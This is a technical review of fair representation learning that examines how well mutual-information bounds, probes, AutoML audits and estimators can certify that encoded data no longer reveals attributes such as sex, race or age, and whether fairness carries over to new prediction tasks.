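The improvement is large for small groups. One of Luo and colleagues' datasets records the income and marital status of Californians in 2018. Married people make up 52% of it, people who never married 35%, and widowed and separated people 2% each. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 between widowed and separated people, the pairwise bound requires $I(Z;S)$ to be at most 0.0002 nats, while the published bound requires at most 0.000002. To guarantee the same gap between married and never-married people, the pairwise bound requires at most 0.0042 nats.

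In some published experiments, even the better bound guarantees nothing about the gap in approval rates between groups. The Health representations of Song and colleagues, with eighteen groups by age and sex, had an estimated 0.17 to 0.28 nats of information about group membership, out of a possible 2.89. Suppose the groups were equal in size, and a rule approved everyone in one group, nobody in another, and half of the people in each of the rest. The largest gap would be 1, but the decisions would carry only 0.077 nats about group membership, less than the estimate for the representations.

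The theorem gives a stronger guarantee for averages over groups. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ingredients to predict how patients would have fared under treatments they did not receive. Here the groups are the treatments, $T$, and the extra error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{I(Z;T)}$. This bound does not depend on the smallest group's share, because the error is averaged over treatments. Similarly, the average absolute difference between each group's approval rate and the overall rate, weighted by group size, is at most $\sqrt{I/2}$ for any number of groups. At 0.17 nats, this limit is 0.29. However, a small group's approval rate can still be far below the overall rate without changing the average much.

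### How much is the guarantee worth?

The theorem's advantage is that a limit on the true $I(Z;S)$ bounds the parity gap for every consumer, even one using a model invented after the producer released the data. A penalty on a classifier's predictions controls the gap for only one task, and training against an adversary protects only against consumers who are no better than the adversary. Each reduction in $I(Z;S)$ lowers the bound, so a producer benefits even without reaching independence. In Gupta and colleagues' representations of the Adult dataset, the measured parity gap fell as mutual information fell.

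But how low is the ceiling at the levels that researchers actually reach? The next table applies both versions of the bound to estimates for Adult, taking them at face value:

| Representation | Estimated $I(Z;S)$ | Published ceiling | Sharper ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, lowest | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| One point in the plot of Gupta and colleagues | 0.035 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
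| Funnel, highest | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Song and colleagues, highest | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| VFAE, lowest | 0.28 | none | 0.79 |

In the training data of *Provably Fair Representations*, 30.8% of men and 11.1% of women earn more than $50,000. Someone who predicted everyone's income perfectly, without trying to be fair, would therefore have a parity gap of 0.197. Only the sharper version of the ceiling in the first row is below that. The other ceilings have some value against a hostile consumer, but they offer little reassurance about an ordinary lender who only wants to predict income.

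The second row comes from a point that Luo and colleagues read off the plot, where the measured gap was about 0.15. They calculate that the published bound would require 0.0025 nats to guarantee a gap that small, a fourteenth of the 0.035 nats the representation had. The unnecessary doubling in the proof accounts for a factor of four, since the sharper form requires 0.010 nats. The plot shows the gap only for particular consumers of the codes, so it doesn't support Luo and colleagues' further conclusion that 0.035 nats is enough in practice to keep the gap to 0.15. The theorem allows a different consumer of the same codes to have a gap of 0.28.

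Madras and colleagues distinguish an indifferent vendor, who only wants accurate predictions, from an adversarial vendor, who wants to discriminate. The theorem bounds the gap an adversarial vendor can produce, but most experiments measure the gaps of indifferent vendors. An income predictor isn't trained to find the rule that best separates men from women. Its gap depends on how much the features that predict income also differ between the sexes, and it can be far below the theorem's bound. If a representation with 0.1 nats of mutual information gives a gap of 0.05, that is useful empirical evidence about one task and the models tried on it, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and the gap could be different on another task.

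A small gap also does not guarantee that the ratio of selection rates is close to 1. Suppose an employer hires 4% of the applicants from one group and nobody from the other. If the groups are the same size, the gap is 0.04 and the decisions carry 0.014 nats of information about group membership. A limit of 0.02 nats, which guarantees a gap of at most 0.2, would allow these decisions. They would still fail the 80% rule, which US employment regulators use to test the ratio of selection rates, because the ratio here is 0. *Provably Fair Representations* shows that limiting the worst gap is not enough to limit the ratio, and that a guarantee about the ratio requires a limit on how strongly any single code can indicate one group.

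A useful guarantee would also require very precise measurement. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 on Adult requires an $I(Z;S)$ of at most 0.0044 nats. The estimates that Song and colleagues report for one of their models are inconsistent by 0.07 nats, about 16 times that limit. The upper bounds available in training are usually too far above the true value to help. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) built a statistical test on the theorem of Gupta and colleagues. The 2025 version of the method replaced it with a trained adversary because the theorem's bound was too loose in practice.

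## Can anyone tell whether the sensitive information is gone?

Most papers train a probe to predict $S$ from $Z$, test it on new people, and call the codes fair if the probe does no better than chance. This is easier than showing that $I(Z;S)$ is below a limit as small as Adult's 0.0044 nats, which most of them don't try to do.

### What a probe can prove

A probe works like the adversary behind $C_2$, except that it is trained after the encoder is finished. The same formula therefore gives a lower bound on $I(Z;S)$, and the gap is the distance between the probe's predictions and the exact probabilities.

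A successful probe proves that the codes contain at least a certain amount of information about $S$. An unsuccessful probe proves very little, because the information may be gone or the probe may have been too simple, badly trained, or trained on too few people. Gupta and colleagues call any fairness claim weak if it relies only on such a test.

When the groups differ in size, measuring accuracy can miss leakage even with the best possible probe. Suppose a third of people have $S=1$. The encoder gives code $a$ to all of them and to half of everyone else, and code $b$ to the rest. People with code $a$ are then evenly split between the two groups, so no probe can beat random guessing on them, and everyone with code $b$ has $S=0$. The best possible probe is right for two thirds of people, the same as always guessing $S=0$. But the code carries 0.17 nats about $S$, and a lender who approves only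 people with code $a$ has a parity gap of 0.5. The probe's AUC is 0.75, which would reveal the leakage. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so comparing a probe's accuracy with the majority guess is a poor test on that dataset.

Another remedy is to test on groups of equal size. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) does this when probing language-model representations of medical records for the patient's recorded race. It trains logistic regression and a small neural network on 20,000 balanced examples and tests them on 2,500 balanced examples. It also probes other versions of the representation, such as an average over all the words of the input, to check whether leakage fell only in the version that training targeted.

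Researchers still use linear probes even though these can miss non-linear patterns. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* reports that adversarial training reduced a linear probe's AUC from 0.746 to 0.542, and cites this as evidence that the training suppressed sensitive information. The drop could also mean that the information remains in a form a linear probe can't detect.

An adversary can miss information that even a linear probe would find. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attribute during training, which suggested that the method was at least partly working. But a separate logistic regression, trained afterwards on the finished codes, still recovered considerable information about the attribute.

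### Codes that passed until someone rescaled them

Gupta and colleagues found a particularly simple way to break the test. They studied two adversarial methods, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, whose inventors had reported near-perfect removal of information about sex on the Adult dataset with almost no loss of accuracy. MaxEnt-ARL trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible, while Adversarial Forgetting learns a mask that blocks parts of the code.

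Gupta and colleagues trained a new classifier to predict sex from the codes, with the same design as the adversary (one hidden layer of 50 units). It did no better than always guessing the majority sex, which is right about 68% of the time. Then they applied standard scaling, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, and the same classifier, trained again, predicted sex easily. Some of these codes gave consumers a larger parity gap than a model trained on the original data with no fairness penalty. Adding batch normalisation to the adversary, so that it rescaled its own inputs during training, made little difference.

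Rescaling is reversible, so it did not change $I(Z;S)$. The probe could also represent the same functions of the codes before and after rescaling, because its first-layer weights can compensate for any change of scale. Rescaling only made the right weights easier to find during training. The first test therefore failed because of how the probe trained, and a bigger probe might well have failed too. Many consumers routinely scale their inputs and would unintentionally recover the hidden information.

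### A much larger search

Cerrato and colleagues replaced the single hand-picked probe with AutoML, software that tries many kinds of model, preprocessing steps and settings and keeps the best. They ran about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 AutoML fits, covering eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records, and recent census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They picked those two states because AutoML predicted race from the original features much better than a linear model did, which suggests a complicated relationship that would be hard to remove.

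For each method and dataset, they split the data 15 times and chose the settings that best predicted the task's label. They then retrained the model at each value of $\gamma$, the weight on the fairness loss, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and gave the codes from its second-to-last layer to AutoML. This produced 7,920 sets of codes, so each set had about 14 probe models on average.

| Method | How it limits dependence on $S$ | Codes | AutoML probe at strong penalties |
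|---|---|---|---|
| VFAE | MMD | Random | Near chance |
| Moyer and colleagues | Bound on mutual information | Random | Near chance |
| BinaryMI | Mutual information of on/off units, computed directly | Random, two-valued | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | The same, without the randomness | Rounded | Near chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
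| NVP | Moves $S$ into one coordinate of an invertible network, then sets it to zero | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| Zemel and colleagues | Equal average weights | Deterministic in the software used | Often well above chance |

In the table, the VFAE and Deep Domain Confusion both penalise MMD, but only the VFAE adds noise to its codes, and only its codes brought accuracy at predicting the sensitive information close to chance. The models also differ in other ways, so the noise may not be the whole reason. BinaryMI and DetBinaryMI are a cleaner comparison, which shows that rounding can work without randomness. The 2013 paper in the last row appears to describe a random, discrete code, but the widely used software version returned continuous numbers that were the same every time.

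No one could have told from the decisions whether the codes still contained sensitive information. All eight methods had roughly similar trade-offs between accuracy and fair decisions, and on COMPAS the DebiasClassifier had the best one, although its codes still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the models' own final classifiers were weak. If $S$ and $Y$ are correlated, a model that predicts $Y$ badly will also treat the groups roughly equally. A consumer who trains a stronger model on the same codes could therefore get less fair decisions.

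There are also reasons to be cautious about the good results. At $\gamma = 1$ the loss has no term for accuracy, so a method can reduce prediction of the sensitive attribute to chance by producing codes that are useless for predicting anything. An AutoML search also gives only a lower bound on how much sensitive information remains, though a better one than a single logistic regression gives.

### Can a deterministic network remove information?

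Cerrato and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. Suppose each layer of a network computes $\sigma(Ax + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a one-to-one function such as tanh or the sigmoid, and nothing adds noise. Then at every layer

$$I(Z;S) = I(X;S)$$

so training removes no information about $S$, however strong the penalty. The argument is that such a network gives different records different codes. In principle, then, someone could turn each code back into its record. The data processing inequality applies in both directions, and neither $X$ nor $Z$ can carry more information about $S$ than the other.

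They state that this holds even if a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, which is wrong for continuous data. For example, a layer that adds two columns together gives the records $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$ the same code, 4. Whenever a layer with matrix $A$ has fewer outputs than inputs, some direction $v$ satisfies $Av = 0$, and moving a record along $v$ doesn't change its code. If $S$ affects the data only along $v$, the layer removes all information about $S$.

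For a finite set of possible records, however, the claim is almost true. Two records $x$ and $x'$ share a code only if $A(x - x') = 0$. For any one pair, the matrices $A$ that satisfy this equation take up no volume among all matrices, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. Finitely many pairs don't change that, so randomly drawn weights will separate all the records with probability one. For example, take a person's age and weekly working hours and compute

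$$z = \text{age} + 0.001 \times \text{hours}$$

A 40-year-old who works 38 hours gets the code 40.038, from which anyone can read both values. Adult contains only whole numbers and categories, so the theorem holds there for almost every choice of weights. Training could still arrive at an exception, such as setting every weight on a column to exactly zero, but ordinary gradient descent rarely produces exact zeros.

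On such data, therefore, $I(Z;S)$ stays at $I(X;S)$ for almost all weights and provides no gradient for training. The penalty can still fall, because MMD and the adversary's loss depend on how far apart the codes are. A producer who sees it fall could easily conclude that information is leaving the codes when it is only getting harder to find.

There are several ways out:

- **Rounding.** Rounding 40.038 to the nearest whole number removes the hours. Computers do some of this anyway. With 32-bit numbers, the sigmoid of anything above about 17 is exactly 1.
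- **Noise.** Suppose hours have a standard deviation of 12, and the encoder adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to $z$. The code then carries at most 0.0003 nats about hours, even for someone who knows the person's age.
- **ReLU.** This common activation function replaces every negative number with zero, so it can merge different records.

ReLU units allow a network to remove information about $S$, but they don't make removal likely. When Cerrato and colleagues gave the DebiasClassifier ReLU units, AutoML predicted $S$ roughly equally well at every penalty strength.

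### One random draw per person

The theorem does not apply to a VAE because its encoder adds noise, so the VAE's fairness depends on the consumer receiving the noisy output. The penalties apply to $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, a single random draw for each person. The mean $\mu$ comes from a deterministic network, the kind that did badly in the tests above.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the encoder gives everyone in one group the mean 0.1 and everyone in the other the mean $-0.1$, with $\sigma = 1$ for all. The groups overlap almost completely, and one draw per person meets the 0.005-nat limit that guarantees a gap of at most 0.1. Averaging $n$ draws for the same person divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$:

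| What the consumer has for each person | $I(\cdot\,;S)$ in nats | Largest possible parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draw | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 10 draws | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 draws | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| The mean $\mu$ | 0.69 | 1 |

Even if one draw of the code is perfectly independent of $S$, two draws together may not be. Suppose the code is either 0 or 1. Half of the people with $S=0$ always get 0, the other half always get 1, and people with $S=1$ get a fresh coin flip every time. A single draw is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups, so $I(Z;S)$ is exactly zero. But two draws for the same person differ half the time if $S=1$ and never if $S=0$, so a consumer with two draws can have a parity gap of 0.5.

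A producer can release extra draws without noticing. It might re-encode its customers' records every month, run an online service that encodes a record whenever someone asks, or send separate draws to two companies that later compare them. The producer can prevent this by drawing once for each person, storing the result and releasing only that. Doing so reduces accuracy somewhat, since honest consumers can't average the noise away either.

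Louizos and colleagues also ran their probes on random draws, so a producer who copies their model but releases the means would need to rerun the probes on the means.

### How much can a sample establish?

Why not skip the probes and estimate $I(Z;S)$ directly? Part of the answer is a theorem by McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. They consider lower bounds that are distribution-free, meaning that they hold with 99% confidence whatever the population looks like. With $N \ge 50$ samples, any such bound will almost always come out at or below

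$$2\ln N + 5$$

no matter how large the true mutual information is. They also found an error in the published proof that MINE, the estimator Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used to score their codes, becomes accurate with a reasonable number of samples.

The limit hardly matters for $I(Z;S)$, because with 50 people it is 12.8 nats, and $I(Z;S)$ can't exceed 0.69 nats for a two-valued attribute. A producer also needs an upper bound, and the situation there is worse. We can see why by adapting the birthday-paradox argument in McAllester and Stratos's proof.

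No distribution-free upper bound on $I(Z;S)$ can certify real-valued codes as fair, however many people the producer tests. Suppose the producer tests $N$ people, and in population A the codes are independent of $S$. We can build population B by drawing many more than $N^2$ codes at random from A's distribution, flipping a coin to assign each code to a group, and giving people only those codes. In B each person's code determines their group, so $I(Z;S)$ is about 0.69 nats. But a sample of $N$ people from B will almost certainly contain no code twice, and without repeats it looks exactly like a sample from A. An upper bound that holds 99% of the time in every population must be at least about 0.69 nats for nearly all samples from B. It must therefore be that large for nearly all samples from A too, where the true value is zero.

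To tell whether the sensitive information is gone, the producer has to know something about the codes in advance. Noise of a known size helps, because it blurs together codes that are very close and so rules out population B. A code with only $k$ possible values is easier still, since the producer can count how often each value occurs. With two groups and a code that is independent of the group, the estimate from counts is too high by about $(k-1)/2N$ nats on average. For the 45,222 people in Adult, a code with 100 values gives an error of about 0.001 nats, well below 0.0044. Ten on/off units have 1,024 possible values, which raises the error to about 0.011 nats.

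Two of the researchers behind *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* later tested neural estimators of mutual information. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that for MINE and a similar estimator the variance is at least about

$$\frac{e^{I} - 1}{n}$$

where $I$ is the true mutual information, $n$ is the batch size, and the network has already learned the ideal function. For a two-valued attribute this is at most $1/n$, which is harmless. For codes that carry 10 nats about people's records, it means a standard deviation of about 15 nats in a batch of 100. This matters for fairness because several upper bounds on $I(Z;S)$ are differences between two large quantities, $I(Z;X)$ and $I(Z;X \mid S)$. A tiny result can depend on two numbers that are each hard to measure.

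Song and Ermon also tested whether the estimators satisfy basic properties on image data. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not grow when the data is processed, and should double for two independent copies. No estimator passed every test. Methods that model the distributions themselves, including one built on VAEs, did badly when the information was small, and methods that train a network to distinguish matched pairs from shuffled pairs did badly when it was large. A fairness audit needs estimates that are accurate when the information is near zero, so the VAE-based approach looks like a poor choice for the final check. Song and Ermon also suggest that the practical successes of these estimators may have little to do with mutual information.

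We could avoid some of this by testing methods on data whose distribution we know. Cerrato and colleagues propose particle physics, where theory describes certain control measurements well and a model's output should be the same for simulated and real events. As they increased the penalty, BinaryMI's outputs for simulated and real events became more alike, while the DebiasClassifier's moved further apart. Good results there would support a method in general, but they wouldn't show that any particular set of codes about people is free of sensitive information.

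### Information that realistic models can use

Perhaps mutual information is too strict a standard. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the encryption learns nothing from them. An encrypted record of a person's sex would likewise have maximal $I(Z;S)$, but a lender who couldn't break the encryption could not act on it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about any highly non-linear encoding.

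Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models, such as all neural networks of a certain size, and measure how much the best of them can learn:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f(s \mid z)\big]$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S)$ is the lowest loss that a model in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without using $Z$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the adversaries of some adversarial training method, usable information is what that method already attempts to minimise.

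Usable information has a big practical advantage, which is that we can estimate it with a guarantee. If no model in $\mathcal{V}$ ever gives a log-probability outside $[-B, B]$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the estimate from $N$ people is within

$$4\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the truth. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise, and it usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

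The guarantee is still far too coarse for the parity theorem. With the full Adult dataset, 90% confidence, and models whose predicted probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, the second term alone is 0.11 nats. That is 24 times the 0.0044 nats the theorem needs to limit the parity gap to 0.1. Reducing the term to 0.0044 nats would require data on about 26 million people.

A more basic limitation is that the guarantee covers only the models in $\mathcal{V}$. Xu and colleagues trained codes on Adult, German credit and Heritage Health against three families of adversary, one based on distances to the training examples and two made of neural networks of different depths. They then attacked each set of codes with all three. An attacker usually extracted the least from codes trained against its own family. In one case, codes trained against the distance-based family looked evenly spread, but a simple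 two-layer network still predicted the sensitive attribute from them with an AUC of 0.857.

The data processing inequality fails for usable information too. Decrypting a message creates usable information where there was none, and a consumer's preprocessing can do the same. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, two representations are equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other. This isn't true for smaller families, so a producer would have to predict how consumers will transform the codes as well as which models they will train. The rescaled codes show that even predicting both may not be enough. Rescaling didn't change which functions the classifier could represent, so with no limit on its weights, the usable information stayed the same. The definition assumes that training finds the best model in the family, which it didn't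 for the first probe.

Consumers may also hold other data. Two sources can each be independent of $S$ and still reveal it together, as they do if $S$ is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ. *Conditional probing* can test for this by training one probe on the other data and the representation together, training another with zeros in place of the representation, and comparing their performance. A producer could run this test with the postcode, or anything else a lender is likely to have.

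The comparison with encryption also makes fair representations look more secure than they are. Cryptographers choose problems that they have good reason to think are hard, and rivals spend years trying to solve them. Nobody designs a fair encoder so that recovering $S$ is hard in that sense. An adversary of a certain size failed to recover $S$ during training, but for the two methods that Gupta and colleagues examined, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation undid the protection.

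## Do the representations stay fair on tasks not used in training?

A task is "unseen" if the consumer predicts the producer's label with a new type of classifier, or predicts a new label. Luo and colleagues want one representation to be fair in both cases. A small enough $I(Z;S)$ would guarantee this, but measuring it precisely enough is hard, so researchers test particular classifiers and labels instead.

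### The same label with a stronger classifier

Gupta and colleagues encoded the Adult data with six methods and trained five types of classifier to predict income from each set of codes. The table gives their scores for three of the classifiers. As before, the maximum score is 1.

| Method | Trained against an adversary | Codes | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
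| Gupta and colleagues | No | Random | 0.309 | 0.246 | 0.303 |
| Song and colleagues, fixed weights | Yes | Random | 0.221 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| Moyer and colleagues | No | Random | 0.192 | 0.105 | 0.166 |
| Madras and colleagues | Yes | Deterministic | 0.235 | 0.105 | 0.089 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | Yes | Deterministic | 0.180 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | Yes | Deterministic | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.025 |

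The method of Madras and colleagues ranked second when the consumer used logistic regression, but with a random forest its score fell by 62% and it ranked fifth. The score combines accuracy and fairness, so lower accuracy alone could have reduced it, but the plots show that the fairness gaps also grew. A few of these representations had small gaps when the consumer used logistic regression or a support vector machine, and larger gaps with a neural network or a random forest.

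Gupta and colleagues blame the limited strength of the adversaries, but a lack of noise in the codes explains the random forest column at least as well. The three methods whose scores collapsed add no noise to their codes. Song and colleagues' method does add noise, and its score rose slightly even though it also uses an adversary. Cerrato and colleagues found the same pattern with AutoML probes. Neither explanation accounts for the two-layer network results, where the score of Moyer and colleagues' method nearly halved even though it uses random codes and no adversary.

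*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* runs a newer version of this test on Alabama records from the American Community Survey (ACS), a US census survey that many researchers now use in place of Adult. It counts three downstream tasks, but all three predict income and differ only in the sensitive attribute (gender, race or age). One of the methods it compares removes only linear correlation with the attribute. As one would expect, that method worked better for consumers who used logistic regression than for those who used random forests or boosted trees.

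### New labels

Song and colleagues trained their encoder without any labels, so neither prediction task was used in training. They used logistic regression to predict income on Adult and credit risk on German credit from its representations. Representations with a higher estimated $I(Z;S)$ had larger parity gaps. They also compressed the data with principal component analysis, a linear method with no fairness penalty. Its codes gave slightly better predictions but much larger parity gaps.

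On Adult, the parity gap clearly grew as the limit on mutual information was relaxed. On German credit, the gap was very low whatever the limit, so it is weak evidence that the limit reduces the gap. The gap was not reported for Health, because the measure compares two groups and Health had eighteen. The useful evidence therefore covers only one label and one simple type of classifier.

Madras and colleagues ran the first detailed test on many new labels, using Heritage Health with age over 70 as the sensitive attribute. Their encoder was trained to reconstruct patients' records while an adversary was trained to detect age. They included reconstruction because the adversary would otherwise remove everything irrelevant to the training label, the Charlson Index. The encoder still depended partly on that label, because the adversary received it as an input to enforce equalised odds.

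They then froze the encoder and took about 20,000 patients it hadn't seen. For each of ten diagnoses, they trained a small neural network, with no fairness penalty, to predict whether a patient had made an insurance claim for that condition. The table shows the equalised-odds gap, which is the difference between the groups' false-positive rates plus the difference between their false-negative rates. It ranges from 0 to 2. The two middle columns are for codes taken from inside a network trained to predict the Charlson Index, first without a fairness penalty and then with one on its predictions.

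| Diagnosis | Raw data | Charlson network | Charlson network, fair predictions | Madras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other metabolic | 0.510 | 0.579 | 0.436 | 0.439 |
| Other neurological | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.332 | 0.199 |
| Skin and autoimmune | 0.324 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.155 |
| Arthropathies | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.373 | 0.188 |
| Acute respiratory | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.223 | 0.051 |
| Trauma | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
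| Average of all ten | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.158 |

Their method had the smallest gap on seven of the ten diagnoses, with only slightly lower accuracy than the others. They report an average reduction of about 20% from the raw-data baseline, but their figures for the ten diagnoses give about 40%. This is encouraging, especially since in general no penalty can enforce equalised odds for an unknown label, but a gap of 0.439 is still large.

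In the fair-predictions column, penalising unfair predictions of the Charlson Index barely reduced the gap on other diagnoses, and on four of the ten the gap was larger than with the raw data. An adversary that received only the network's predictions did no better, with an average gap of 0.249. When Madras and colleagues added reconstruction to that adversary's model, the MMD between the age groups fell about thirtyfold, but a probe still predicted age with 79% accuracy, compared with 74% for always guessing the majority group. So the large drop in MMD didn't mean that the codes revealed less about age.

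### Deleting attributes after training

A producer may not know which attributes a consumer will need to protect. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, designed a VAE for this situation. A disentangled code is one in which each coordinate follows a single real factor, such as the shape or the position of an object. Theirs has a general part $z$ and one coordinate $b_j$ for each sensitive attribute $s_j$, and training maximises

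$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(x \mid z,b) + \alpha \ln p(s \mid b)\big] - \gamma D_{KL}\Big(q(z,b) \,\Big\|\, q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big) - D_{KL}\big(q(z,b \mid x) \,\|\, p(z,b)\big)$$

The $\alpha$ term trains each $b_j$ to predict its own attribute, and the $\gamma$ term makes the $b_j$ independent of each other and of $z$. A consumer can delete $b_1$ to make decisions that don't depend on $s_1$, or delete several coordinates to protect a combination of attributes. The encoder needs the attributes only during training.

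These two aims conflict when the attributes are correlated. If $b_1$ determines $s_1$ and $b_2$ determines $s_2$, then $b_1$ and $b_2$ can be independent only if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are. Otherwise, a consumer who deletes $b_1$ and keeps $b_2$ still has some information about $s_1$.

Creager and colleagues tested the model with one new label on each of three datasets. The first contained artificial images of white shapes, sampled so that shape and horizontal position were correlated. Deleting the shape coordinate almost eliminated the gap in predictions of position and barely reduced accuracy, while other disentangling VAEs reduced the gap by at most about 0.05.

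The results on real data were less clear. One dataset described 1,994 US neighbourhoods, and the new label was the rate of violent crime. The sensitive attributes were the share of residents who are Black, Black residents' average income, and the share of residents who don't speak English well. The other was CelebA, with heavy makeup as the label and "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male" as the sensitive attributes. The model often had the best trade-off, but no model did well for every combination of attributes. For faces that were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, the model found no solution with a small gap.

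The CelebA experiment also supports the earlier warning about releasing means. When Creager and colleagues trained consumers' networks on the encoder's means instead of random draws, accuracy rose but the parity gaps became much worse. Their main CelebA results used a fresh draw for every training batch, because the networks overfitted when given one stored draw per image. A producer who releases one draw per person, as the theory recommends, should therefore expect lower accuracy than these results suggest.

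### Does disentanglement help without a penalty?

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether disentangled codes are fairer even if the producer never sees the sensitive attribute. They took 12,600 models, trained with six VAE-based methods on seven sets of images of simple shapes, toys and cars. They treated each pair of factors in turn as the label and the sensitive attribute, and trained more than 90,000 predictors on the codes, using boosted decision trees and 10,000 labelled images. They measured unfairness as

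$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_s TV\big(p(\hat y),\, p(\hat y \mid s)\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of values the attribute can take. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups of equal size, this is half the parity gap.

Average unfairness reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets, even though the label and the attribute were always independent. To see how this can happen, suppose $y$ and $s$ are independent fair coin flips, and the image shows only whether at least one of them came up heads. The most accurate consumer predicts heads for $y$ exactly when the image shows at least one head. It therefore predicts heads every time $s$ is heads but only half the time when $s$ is tails, so the parity gap is 0.5.

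Higher scores on five of the six common measures of disentanglement correlated with lower unfairness on every dataset. However, disentangled codes also allowed more accurate predictions, and when $y$ and $s$ are independent, a perfectly accurate predictor has no parity gap. To separate the two effects, Locatello and colleagues compared each model with the five closest to it in accuracy. The correlation with fairness weakened but mostly remained, with exceptions on two datasets.

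They also found that the most accurate predictor was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. Choosing a predictor by its accuracy would be dangerous on a task like predicting income, where a perfect predictor has a substantial gap. The correlations also depend on which models the study included, and don't limit the gap of any particular consumer.

### Fair on one label, unfair on another

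In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing the standard methods on many labels. They trained encoders with one label per dataset, then trained a small neural network to predict each of four new labels from the codes. The ACS data covers 183,896 Californians, with sex as the attribute and income above $50,000 as the training label. The Health data has 218,415 records, with age over 60 as the attribute and a non-zero Charlson Index as the training label.

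| New label | Agrees with training label | Parity gap on raw data |
|---|---|---|
| ACS: earnings | 86.3% | 0.066 |
| ACS: income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 0.055 |
| ACS: travel time to work | 59.3% | 0.066 |
| ACS: weeks worked | 54.5% | 0.054 |
| Health: other metabolic | 70.3% | 0.394 |
| Health: other neurological | 63.3% | 0.242 |
| Health: arthropathies | 61.9% | 0.174 |
| Health: miscellaneous 2 | 50.0% | 0.201 |

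(The agreement figures overstate how closely the labels are related. If "no" is the commoner answer for both arthropathies and the Charlson label, two unrelated labels with the same frequencies would agree for 56% of patients.)

Pouget and colleagues tested the methods of Moyer and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, as well as FARE and a method based on invertible networks. All five did reasonably well on labels close to the training label, such as earnings and metabolic conditions, and much worse on distant ones. On Health, some of the supposedly fair codes led to larger parity gaps than the raw data did. FARE achieved reasonable results when it was retrained on each new label, so it was possible to predict these labels fairly. On ACS, the raw-data gaps are so small that a failure would be hard to see.

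The ranking of methods changed too. FARE looked best on the training labels, but the method of Kim and colleagues matched or slightly beat it on several others. A producer who picks a method by its published score on one label may therefore pick one that does worse on other labels.

Pouget and colleagues then replaced the training label with a reconstruction loss. FARE groups people with a decision tree and gives everyone in a leaf the same code. With the reconstruction loss, it did much better on distant labels and worse on close ones. The other two methods they tested this way improved only a little. The change can also leave FARE without its guarantee, which generally cannot be computed for trees with more than 200 leaves, and they tried trees with up to 12,800.

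The result for Moyer and colleagues' method is hard to interpret. Pouget and colleagues say they gave reconstruction no weight in the main comparison, but Moyer and colleagues' bound on $I(Z;S)$ includes a reconstruction term. If the setting removed that term as well, Pouget and colleagues tested a different penalty.

### Why fairness fails to transfer

The simplest cause is a penalty computed only from predictions of one label. In the earlier town with two postcodes, suppose a producer's code contains each person's income band and postcode. If income doesn't depend on group and loan repayment depends only on income, the predictions of repayment have no parity gap and the penalty is zero. But if a car insurer uses the same code to predict claims, which are more common in North, and charges everyone there more, the parity gap is 0.6. A penalty on the code would have detected the 0.193 nats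 of information about group in the postcode, if the estimate was reasonably accurate.

A code could lead to a larger gap than the raw data, though it is less obvious how. Suppose there are two age groups of equal size, and a disease affects 60% of older people and 40% of younger people. The raw data includes a blood test that is right for 90% of people with the disease and 90% of those without it. A classifier that follows the test flags 58% of older people and 42% of younger people, a gap of 0.16.

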